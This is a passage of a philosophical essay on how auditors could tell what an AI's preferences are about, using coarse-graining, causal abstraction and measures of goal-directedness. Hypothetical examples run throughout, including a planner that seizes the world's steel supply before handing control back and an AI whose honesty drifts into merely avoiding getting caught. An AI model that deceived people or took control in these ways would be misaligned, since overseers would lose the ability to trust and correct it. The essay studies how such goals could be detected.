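Shalizi and Moore also measure a description's predictive efficiency, the share of the information in its present state that bears on its future. By this measure, some coarse descriptions are more efficient than the exact one. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits. About 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise every millisecond, so 28.9 bits are useful for predicting the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the exact microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits,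 and its efficiency is only 0.5 even over a nanosecond and would be close to zero over a millisecond.

The dynamics don't single out one set of macrostates. Engineers can describe a gas by its overall temperature and volume, or by its density at each place, and both descriptions have well-tested laws. Shalizi and Moore think the two coexist because they are used to answer different questions, and they conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". On their account, the observer first chooses a question, and the dynamics then determine everything else.

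### Grouping states by slow time scales

In *Coarse grains*, Lawrence Schulman and Bernard Gaveau try to define macrostates by a system's dynamics rather than by an observer's question. They group two microstates together if the system passes quickly from one to the other, and separate them if it takes a long time. The molecules of a gas in a bottle rearrange constantly, but the gas leaks out slowly, so the exact arrangement is a detail and the amount of gas is a macroscopic variable.

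They represent the dynamics by a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state in one step. Any departure from equilibrium is then a mixture of patterns, each of which shrinks by its own factor λ at every step. With λ = 0.999, about 37 percent of a pattern is left after a thousand steps, while with λ = 0.5, almost nothing is left after ten. If Aₖ(x) is the value that pattern k assigns to state x, the distance between two states is the square root of

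d²(x, y) = Σₖ (Aₖ(x) − Aₖ(y))² / (1 − |λₖ|ᵗ).

The denominator is small for slow patterns, so states are far apart if they differ in something that changes slowly. A program then groups nearby states.

The method can find variables that nobody specified in advance. One test used a model magnet, a ring of six atoms that each point up or down, giving 64 possible states. The program sorted these states into fourteen groups. States in the same group had nearly the same magnetisation, although the program had no instruction to look for it.

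But the formula contains t, the time scale of observation, and the choice of t makes a large difference. In another test, a particle hops at random around a ring of fifty sites, and the distance between two sites depends on how likely the particle is to get from one to the other in t steps. With t = 10, sites more than ten steps apart never belong together. With t = 1,000, the distances from a given site range only from 3.87 to 3.96, so all fifty sites might end up in one group. Schulman and Gaveau acknowledge that their prescription isn't unique and that the groups, and therefore entropy, depend on this time scale. They also offer several distance formulas and usually set the number of groups themselves.

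The macrostates also depend on what the observer can distinguish. Some laboratories can separate carbon-12 from carbon-14 and others can't, as with Jaynes's two kinds of argon. Schulman and Gaveau respond that the dynamics must then include the observer, because an observer who distinguishes the isotopes does so by interacting with them.

Slow time scales are still a common basis for choosing macrostates. According to *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (2011), if a system moves much faster within macrostates than between them, the macrostates are autonomous, meaning that the equation for them no longer needs the microscopic detail. *Patterns that persist* (2021) similarly uses a system's slow patterns to sort its states. *Macrostate Data Clustering* calls coarse-grainings "not arbitrary" because they are useful only where the time scales of fast and slow motions are far enough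 apart. Schulman and Gaveau's method fails without such a gap.

### Ismael on the arrow of causation

Causes seem to come before their effects, but the exact laws don't distinguish the two directions of time. The asymmetry shows up only in a macroscopic description, so we might suspect, as with Rovelli's coloured balls, that it comes from how we happen to look at the world. Ismael (2023) examines this question in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*.

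She agrees that some grouping of microstates would reverse the arrow. One such group can be made by following each microstate in a familiar macrostate for a hundred years and then reversing all the motions. Any world in that group will spend the next century running backwards. It still counts as a group, even though its points would be scattered through the space of microstates.

Ismael thinks the more useful question is which groupings a physical agent could use. An agent needs sensors and a way to act on its surroundings, and it has to learn what its actions do. She cites a model by Peter Evans, Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel in which any such agent uses up energy, so that its sense of before and after matches the direction in which entropy rises. She compares agents to the turbines in a dam. Physics explains why a turbine turns with the water, but the turbine is there because somebody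 wanted to exploit the flow. In her account, agents likewise exist because there is rising entropy to exploit. A footprint is evidence of a foot only because the universe started in a low-entropy state, and a deer that can read the signs of a recent lion hunt does better than one that can't.

Given the macrostate, knowing the exact microstate hardly changes the probabilities of later macroscopic events, unless the agent also knows about every stray molecule and particle that might interfere. Gathering such knowledge also takes energy. Ismael concludes that our perspective is not accidental. She calls her position "thoughtful perspectivalism". It holds that the macroscopic view is one of many, but that the patterns it reveals are real.

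This is a strong reply to the view that macroscopic descriptions are just a human habit. An AI with cameras and motors would face the same constraints, so it would probably track similar variables. However, the argument is about which variables an agent benefits from sensing and using, and it doesn't follow that an agent can only want things described in terms of those variables.

### When regularities and observers come apart

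In their 2012 book *The Road to Maxwell's Demon*, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker distinguish the sets of microstates that an observer can tell apart from the sets that obey the regularities of thermodynamics. The word "macrostate" is usually used for both. According to the quotations in Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó's *How macrostates come about?*, Hemmo and Shenker consider it a contingent fact about human beings that the two overlap to a useful degree.

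Hemmo and Shenker's macrostates are of the first kind. They are relative to an observer but still objective, because they come from a physical correlation between the observer and the system. Gömöri and colleagues make this precise. Each mercury level in a thermometer corresponds to a different set of the gas's microstates, and the sets don't overlap. A pressure gauge on the same container divides the microstates differently. Two observers who measure a system together may end up with one common grouping, two different groupings, or nothing that properly counts as a grouping.

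Robertson could accept all of this and say that science is interested in the second kind of set. Te Vrugt doubts that this covers actual practice. He agrees that physicists looking for autonomous laws do well to choose particular variables, chiefly conserved quantities such as energy, but he also considers some applications of coarse-graining legitimate that rest only on the limits of human observers. Even with the favoured variables, physicists build the relevant density by assuming as little as possible beyond what they know, so the density still depends on their knowledge. In quantum theory, *Macroscopicity and observational deficit in states, operations, and correlations* (Nagasawa, Wakakuwa and colleagues, 2025) ties macroscopic states more closely to the observer by defining them as the coarse descriptions that one can infer from macroscopic measurements.

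### What the dynamics can settle about preferences

Auditors could agree to describe the world of 2050 only in variables that predict their own future and still disagree about which states there are. One auditor might record the local densities of air in a room, while another records only the total amount of air, the volume and the temperature. Both descriptions are autonomous in this sense. If an AI wants more air in the left half of the room than in the right, it has a preference about states under the first description, but no state in the second corresponds to what it wants.

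The restriction does have one attractive result. Suppose a man promised a dying friend that he would burn some letters without reading them. The letters are now ash, the man is dead, and no one could find any trace of whether he read them. Whether he did will make no difference to any future observation, so Shalizi and Moore's rule assigns both histories to the same state. His daughter may still care a great deal whether he kept his word.

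If he left a diary, the diary matters for prediction, because people may read it. What he actually did matters only through the diary and other traces. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, has a formula that fits this case. Let A be a later event, B the present macroscopic facts and b the exact microscopic ones. Then A is autonomous of b, given B, if b is relevant by itself but

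P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B).

She allows for exceptions, such as a stray piece of debris destroying a glider, and she attributes autonomy to particular facts rather than to whole sciences. Here A is what people will come to believe about the man, and B includes the diary. Once B is known, the exact microstate adds almost nothing to a prediction of A, even though under reversible laws it also contains the truth about the letters. A description chosen to predict its own future therefore includes the diary but leaves out what the man did.

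That is close to the distinction Byrnes wanted to draw between "never get caught lying" and "never lie". A self-predicting description includes the records and witnesses that matter for getting caught, but once it has the records, it leaves out the lie itself.

However, the result depends on starting from quantities that somebody can measure. If any grouping of exact microstates is allowed, we could group them by whether anyone has ever told a lie. Under reversible laws, this is a property of the present microstate, and once it is true it stays true. No variable's future value is easier to predict from its present value, and none changes more slowly. Once nobody is left who could lie, its value stays fixed, like that of a conserved quantity. Schulman and Gaveau's method would not find this grouping, but only because their models move between states at random, so the present state doesn't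 preserve the past.

Some further condition has to exclude this grouping. One could require that the variable help to predict something else that agents can measure, but then the choice of variables depends on agents' abilities again. Another option is to require that the variable add up over the parts of a system, as energy and the number of paperclips do. That condition would be purely physical, but Shalizi and Moore say they cannot explain why so many good macroscopic variables meet it. Without an explanation, the requirement only describes what physicists have found useful so far.

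Choosing macrostates by their predictive value also excludes distinctions that preferences can depend on. A machine might want the ball on a certain roulette wheel to land on red at noon on 1 January 2050. On a fair wheel, the colour of one spin does not help predict the next, so if an observer records only colours, Shalizi and Moore's procedure merges red and black into a single state. Yet the machine's preference is clearly about the distant future, and it would give the machine good reason to gain control of the wheel.

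To rig the wheel, the machine would have to consider the speed of the ball, the tilt of the table and the habits of the staff, which all help predict what happens next. It would plan with these variables and rank its plans by the resulting colour. The dynamics give any capable agent a strong reason to plan with self-predicting variables, because its predictions would keep failing if it used others, but they give it no reason to care about those variables for their own sake.

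The dynamics therefore make some states more useful than others, but they don't fix which ones an agent can have preferences about. They do determine whether a proposed description has laws of its own, how long those laws hold, and which details someone using it can safely ignore. An auditor could learn from them which variables a paperclip maximizer and an honest assistant would both need to get anything done. The auditor would have to examine the two systems themselves to find out which variables either one ranks its plans by.

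## The view that the agent's own representation fixes the states

A system that chooses between plans may already contain a coarse-graining. It can predict and judge the outcome of each plan only in terms of its own concepts. If it would describe two arrangements of matter in the same way, it gives them the same score, so its concepts group microstates. On this view, nobody outside the agent has to choose which states its preferences are about. An auditor only has to find out which states the agent distinguishes.

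### A planner that scores its own plans

The corrigible paperclip maximizer that Byrnes sketched in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* is a planner of this kind. It scores each plan by how well it matches two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks the plan with the best combination of scores, perhaps a weighted average. Byrnes expects such an AI to learn its concepts much as people do, from books or videos. He compares "the humans will remain in control" to "going to the football game", which covers what people do now, what they do later and what they expect to happen afterwards.

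Suppose this planner compares two plans. In the first, it runs a factory and takes orders from humans until 2050. In the second, it seizes the world's steel supply in 2031 and hands power back in 2049. It might give the first plan 0.6 for paperclips and 0.9 for human control, and the second 0.95 and 0.1. If the two concepts have equal weight, the first plan wins, 0.75 to about 0.53. The second wins once paperclips get more than about 70 percent of the weight.

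Humans are in control at the end of both plans, so the score of 0.1 must come from what happens in between. An auditor could test for future-state preferences by changing the middle of a plan as the planner represents it, keeping the predicted ending the same, and seeing which scores change. This would change the control score but leave the paperclip score the same. The test works only because the planner's descriptions are coarse enough for different middles to share an ending. Nobody could run it on exact microstates, because under reversible laws any change to the middle also changes the ending.

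The rewriting argument's ranking V of final microstates still exists for a planner committed to never lying, but the planner doesn't compute it, since it neither represents microstates nor runs the laws of physics backwards. Whether a planner computes V can't be determined from behaviour alone, but an auditor who can edit the planner's beliefs might be able to tell. Suppose the auditor makes it believe that a plan contains a lie, without changing any of its predictions about 2050. The planner will lower the plan's score if it scores plans by whether they contain lies, but not if it scores them by the state of the world in 2050.

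That would also settle the dispute between Ana and Ben. Whether an agent committed to a truthful first answer has a preference about the final state depends on whether it scores its plans by the answer or by the card on the table, not on what either auditor wrote down.

Vague concepts make the grouping less definite. A commenter asked Byrnes to express "the humans will remain in control" mathematically for some simple environment, fearing that a powerful optimizer would find plans that scored well but were terrible. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, though human brains obviously use them, and added that he had become "somewhat more skeptical" of this line of research. The vagueness matters less for classifying the planner than for controlling it, since a score of 0.7 still puts a plan in some group. But if the planner gave the same plan 0.7 under one description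 and 0.2 under another, an auditor would have no single grouping to find.

The view also doesn't cover agents that have no plans. In another exchange, Byrnes considered an agent that wiggles its arm in every possible situation. Like Shah's twitching robot, it maximizes some utility function, but it has only a policy and never compares possible futures. The other commenter pointed out that a programmer would probably choose the arm-wiggling code partly for its consequences, even though the code doesn't evaluate them. If an agent's scores fix its states, the wiggling agent has no future-state preference, however others describe it. That seems right for arm-wiggling, but a system could also gather money and computers by habit, without scoring any plans, and an auditor would then need a behavioural measure of goal-directedness to identify it.

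### The concepts an agent plans with

Even a planner with clear concepts may use more than one set of them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2024), Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy rather than, say, whether to have something spicy, and the question she starts with can change what she eats. Aronowitz calls a way of dividing up acts and situations a *state space*. She concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, because those values survive in her state space.

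On the rival view, a state space merely reflects values that are located somewhere else. Aronowitz accepts this for some machines. A designer who wants a robot to get through hedge mazes quickly can fix the reward first, and then look for the description c with the highest "value of representation":

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here U(π_c) is the expected value of the best policy that uses the description, and C(c) is the penalty for computing with it. A robot that walks through hedge mazes might need only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs their heights. An observer could guess from the two descriptions alone which robot had which job. But the descriptions add nothing to what the robots value, because the designer derived them from the rewards.

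Human state spaces have other sources. In an experiment that Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when the direction of motion changed, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Their current goals probably don't explain this. Aronowitz concludes that for humans, and for other agents with limited computing power, the state space is part of the basis of valuing. She exempts ideal agents because in Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of an act doesn't depend on how the agent divides the possibilities.

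This supports the idea that an agent's own grouping is a real feature of the agent, but it makes it harder to say that an agent has only one. Another of her characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows the coating matters much more to birds. The grouping he plans with therefore differs from the one that reflects what he cares about. An AI could be divided in the same way if its reward penalized lies but it planned only in terms of satisfied and dissatisfied users. An auditor would call the AI honest based on its reward, but might not based on its plans.

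Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, use a related idea to separate a system's own goals from goals that an observer reads into it. In what they call *internal coarse-graining*, a system compresses its own microscopic states into a few variables, which then constrain what its parts do. For example, *E. coli* bacteria suppress genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in their usual surroundings a loss of oxygen tends to follow. When experimenters reversed that pattern, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response. By contrast, some simple vehicles with sensors wired directly to their motors appear to pursue something, but they contain no such variable, and Horibe and Suzuki consider their goals illusory.

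Large language models pass this part of the test. Horibe and Suzuki accept that these models compress their inputs into internal variables that constrain what they do next, but deny that they are agents, because training fits them to objectives that someone else specified. That may be a reasonable way to define autonomy, but it doesn't help to identify dangerous systems. A paperclip maximizer would seek the world's steel whether its goal came from an engineer or its own metabolism. Training also doesn't guarantee that a system's variables match the objective. Horibe and Suzuki themselves mention artificial agents that evolved to forage against competitors and kept the same habits in tests without competitors.

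They also concede that the available measures of internal coarse-graining are external evaluations, so an outside observer still has to identify the variables, even though these may belong to the system.

### When the concepts change

An AI that plans for 2050 will probably learn a lot before then, and it may replace the concepts it uses now. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal has no obvious meaning in the new model, and it can't plan until it reinterprets the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

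De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. If U scores the states of the old model and φ assigns each new state to an old one, possibly with some uncertainty, the agent can score a new state s by the average value of U over φ(s). To find φ, he looks for the translation that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible, so that they predict the same sights after the same movements.

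He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The first two columns below show the best translation found in ten runs of a simple search. The third column gives the agent's new values, and the fourth shows what they would have been if it had wanted to stand in the second cell.

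| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Value if the goal was cell 4 | Value if the goal was cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as most people would expect. The agent that wanted the second cell now half wants the middle one, and it is harder to judge whether that is right. De Blanc admits that the first agent could also be interpreted, with some strain, as wanting cell 4 of the longer corridor, one step short of the end, because it would go there if it counted cells from the left. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

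The choice of translation could move a preference from one of Byrnes's categories to the other. Suppose an AI wants to avoid lying, and it learned a single concept of lying from cases where people told lies and others found out. Later it learns to distinguish saying something false from saying something that people will discover to be false. Both fit the cases it learned from, so it could translate its old concept into either. With the first translation it still wants to be honest, but with the second it only wants not to get caught.

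Byrnes calls what happens when concepts break down in unfamiliar situations "a very important and hard and open question". He suggests that an AI could notice when the associations that make up a concept no longer agree, and then rate the plan lower or ask a human what to do. In the case of lying, that would mean asking before settling on either translation.

#### Preferences without complete states

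Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that an agent's preferences need not be about complete physical states. He rejects a view he calls "reductive utility", which holds that a rational agent has a utility function that computes a number from a complete physical configuration of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks.

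Requiring that a program can compute the number also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose you get 10 points if you ever press a button and lose 10 if you never do. A program that examines a complete history of the universe day by day can stop as soon as it finds a press. But if you never press it, the program searches forever and never outputs the loss.

Demski prefers the theory of Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events it can think about, such as "I press the button". Jeffrey's averaging formula still applies whenever an event divides into finer cases, but finest cases need not exist. The agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, so the theory treats neither as more basic. Suppose the agent assigns probability one-half to never pressing the button, one-quarter to pressing it on the first day, one-eighth to pressing it on the second,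 and so on. Its prospects are worth 0 points at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two. The agent can calculate this without inspecting any complete history, and it would press the button immediately.

If Demski is right, the rewriting argument attributes to the agent a preference about the complete final state, which the agent's preferences need not involve. An outsider who believes in microstates can still construct V, but V would describe the outsider's model of the agent.

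A reviewer of the essay agreed that nobody should define preferences on quarks, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offered at best a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the agent's propositions are in or how the agent revises the values it assigns to them as it learns. The reviewer would keep a utility function, define it on whatever large-scale description the agent cares about, and treat physics as a more detailed account of the same things. Demski doubted that this would work for humans, who seem to switch between several such descriptions when they judge what is valuable. Both let the agent's concepts determine what its preferences are about, but neither gives an outsider a way to discover those concepts.

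### Matching a network to an algorithm

The concepts in a trained neural network aren't labeled. If programmers write the planning procedure, they know where it outputs its scores, but the concepts those scores depend on are still patterns of activity that training produced. If training also produces the planning procedure, programmers may not even know where the scores are.

One approach is *causal abstraction*, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. For a match to count, changing something in the network must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present this as a more precise form of the condition that Chalmers used to stop rocks from running programs. If τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm,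 and ω translates changes to one into changes to the other, the condition is

τ(result of running the network with change i) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(i).

Their example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs, x₁ and x₂, match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. In the corresponding network, one unit holds the larger of x₁ − x₂ and 0, and another holds the larger of x₂ − x₁ and 0. These units are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, so checking whether they are equal translates into the algorithm's first check.

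Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 0, 0. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the output is 0. Suppose we then overwrite the two units with the values they would have if the first two inputs were 1, 1. The algorithm's first check would now succeed, so its output would become 1, and the network's output also changes to 1. An auditor could look for a "this plan contains a lie" variable by copying activity from one plan to another and checking whether the score changes as it should.

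The auditor's findings depend on which variables they look for. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm that also checks whether the first pair matches, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. The two algorithms' variables are one-to-one translations of each other. Changing the result of the first check while holding the other variable fixed changes the output in the first algorithm, but not in the second, because there the other variable is already the answer. Whether an AI's choice depends on its belief that a plan contains a lie could similarly depend on what an auditor holds fixed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction carries over when someone redescribes a network by a one-to-one translation. The formal definition alone therefore gives little reason to prefer one set of variables.

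#### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom can make the method empty. They allow the auditor to redescribe each layer of a network by any one-to-one map before matching it to an algorithm. They then show that a network fits *every* algorithm for a task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, though perhaps an infinite one, as strings of text do.
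- No layer loses information, so different inputs never lead to the same internal state.
- In every layer, some internal state would produce any given answer.
- The steps of the algorithm can be laid out in the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption plays the same role as reversible laws in the rewriting argument. If different inputs never lead to the same internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can sort the internal states however the algorithm requires. The theorem covers only changes that copy in values from other inputs, but researchers usually make changes of this kind.

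This makes the rewriting argument apply to the agent's internal states too. A planner that scores plans for lies and a planner that scores final microstates by V always choose the same plan, so they are two algorithms for the same task. If the five assumptions hold, an auditor with an unrestricted map can match the same network to both algorithms. The earlier test, in which the auditor edits a belief about lying and leaves beliefs about 2050 alone, doesn't help, because the map determines which internal states count as which belief.

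Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that violate the last assumption. In one task, a small network had to do what the four-input algorithm does, but with lists of numbers as inputs. As earlier research had found, the match got worse in the third layer with linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's activity. The match was nearly perfect in every layer with a more flexible, non-linear map. The most complex map also predicted the effect of changes with over 80 percent accuracy in untrained networks with random weights.

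A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. The non-linear maps still reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, so a score of 100 percent doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

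### Which limits restore content

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear match improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that networks store concepts linearly, but that they can't justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. There is also growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. An auditor who used only linear maps could miss a plan to deceive people if the network stored it non-linearly.

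Another option is to ask how complicated a map has to be. For the largest Pythia model, a map with eight layers gave an almost perfect match throughout training, while maps with one or two layers did so only after the model had learned the task. The auditor would compare a trained network with a random one, and would credit the trained network only with algorithms that it fits under much simpler maps than the random one needs. That would probably exclude V, because a map that found exact microstates in a planner's activity would have to compute most of the physics itself. Aaronson's objection to the chess-playing waterfall was similar. But someone has to decide how to measure complexity and how much to allow. Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read information out of a network, and never settled it.

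Geiger and colleagues also warn that lax limits on the map would let auditors attribute too many concepts to a network. They think the best way to approach these questions is through generalization and prediction. A map that captures something real in a network should also work on cases that weren't used to build it. Sutter and colleagues have evidence that this requirement excludes some maps. Their non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but had low accuracy when trained on one set of names and tested on another. They describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the examples at hand without capturing anything that applies beyond them.

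Generalization is the most promising of these limits because it doesn't assume any particular way of storing concepts. But someone has to decide which new cases count, since the same map passed with new sentences and failed with new names. For a planner, the important new cases are plans that would give it a chance to deceive people or take control, and an auditor might have few realistic examples of those to test a map on.

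Using the agent's own concepts therefore moves the arbitrary choice from the grouping of states of the world to the map between the agent's network and its concepts. The new choice is narrower, and evidence bears on it. No further fact about the cards could show whether to use Ana's records or Ben's. But if the two auditors used different maps of the network, they could each predict how changing its internal states would affect the agent's behavior, then make the changes and see whose predictions failed. They would still disagree if one auditor read "never lie" where the other read "never get caught" and both maps passed every test they could run.

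## The view that being an agent with goals depends on a frame

An auditor who searches a network for the concepts it plans with has already assumed that the network, or some part of it, is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nobody can establish this without first making several choices, which they collectively call a reference frame. If they are right, then before anyone groups the microstates of 2050, someone has to choose a frame in which the AI has preferences at all.

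### Four properties and four choices

Abel and colleagues adapt a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others, in which an agent has four properties. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before looking for each property.

| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick |
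| Source of action: what the system does originates in it | The variables in a causal model | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall |
| Normativity: the system has goals | A principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones | A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20° |
| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of its goals | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting | A fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but the rule never changes |

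The choice of causal variables is a coarse-graining, because a causal model includes some variables and discards the rest. In a model with only the room's temperature, the thermostat and the heater, a working thermostat determines when the heater comes on. A more detailed model might include the metal strip inside the thermostat, which bends as the air cools until it closes a circuit and starts the heater. In that model, the heater starts because the air bends the strip, and no action originates in the thermostat. The other choices are different in kind. Adaptivity, for instance, requires grouping the system's behaviours, which need not involve grouping states of the world.

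The argument shows that an observer has to make these choices, but Abel and colleagues also call them arbitrary, which is harder to establish. They claim that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers about the source of action, but in many other cases all the plausible sets might agree. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one could choose the frame that predicts or explains the most.

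### Crediting a system with beliefs and goals

That suggestion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it, then working out what it would do if it were rational. Physics works better for a rock sliding down a hill. But the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians. When hundreds of AI agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, their goal of hacking it came from another AI agent, not from a human. The survey still calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure.

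McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of the strategy in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment that supplies the inputs, reacts to the system's actions and sometimes emits a success signal, which the system can't see. The observer may use this environment to interpret the system if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success. The environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

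The honest AI has at least two permissible readings. In one, it succeeds at the end of 2050 if it has never lied. In the other, it succeeds if its ledger is clean at the end of 2050. On this second reading, it also believes, whatever evidence it sees, that the ledger records every lie and that nobody can alter it. Telling the truth is the best policy under both readings, but the first gives the AI a preference about its conduct and the second a preference about a future state.

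Every system has at least one permissible reading, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour isn't random, some reading even makes that behaviour the only optimal one. To construct it, the observer imagines an environment where a single departure from what the system does would make success impossible. This goes further than Shah's proof that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because the observer also invents the system's beliefs.

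Two readings of a system can also attribute different beliefs to it while fitting all the same actions. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at its first step and moving to room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it moves to room Y, where only action B would bring a first success. It can't tell the rooms apart. Since it needs to succeed only once, it should choose B. One permissible reading is that it is certain it's in Y. Another is that it thinks it's probably in X, where nothing it does matters any more.

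McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that their framework allows several readings. But they acknowledge that the framework can't rank these readings, and they doubt that the trivial one would ever help explain a real agent.

### A score that depends on the variables

A natural way to rank readings is by how well they predict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, they work out how a system would behave if it pursued that function with a certain amount of skill and was otherwise as random as possible. They choose the amount of skill that best predicts the real behaviour, and compare the prediction with pure guesswork:

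score = average of [log(predicted probability of the actual move) − log(1 / number of possible moves)].

When there are several moves, their scores are added together. If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function of the chosen variables gives.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse makes one move. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80 percent. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

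These scores assume that the utility depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The same calculation gives different results for other variables:

| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Which side it ends up on | Which side it ends up on and where the cheese was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
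| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cheese-seeking mouse scores 0 in the second column of numbers because a utility that depends only on the mouse's side gives the same prediction wherever the cheese is. The mouse goes to each side half the time, so no such prediction does better than chance.

As with the cards, Ana and Ben will disagree about which mouse has a goal if Ana records whether each mouse got the cheese and Ben records where it ended up. If they pool their records, they will agree, but then every mouse that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, including one that always runs away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, given a rich enough set of utility functions, every non-random policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

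A larger experiment used the best policies for a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, and widened the goal from one square to as many as four. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for the actual reward function fell. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares as if only those counted. An observer who went by behaviour alone would therefore have inferred a narrower goal than the agent's actual one.

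A high score also doesn't establish which date a goal is about. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. Auditors therefore don't have to wait until 2050 to find evidence of a goal for that year. But an AI that amasses steel in 2031 might want the steel for its own sake, or it might want to use it to have paperclips in 2050. Its score for 2031 would be high in both cases, although Byrnes's category depends on which goal it has.

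### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model that someone applied to it.

Several of their examples alter the mouse's grid. If there is no cheese, looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering. If a stone replaces the mouse, it does as well as a stone can. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero whenever a system can't affect the utility, which seems reasonable in both cases, since there is no evidence of a goal. The case is harder if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, because whether the mouse affects anything then depends on whether the two routes into the hole count as different outcomes.

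The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In general, it is hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. An experimenter can test any particular condition, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but there will always be conditions that nobody has tested.

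A second mouse adds a practical difficulty. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while A is making similar guesses about B. The methods Rajcic and Søgaard consider for such cases need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

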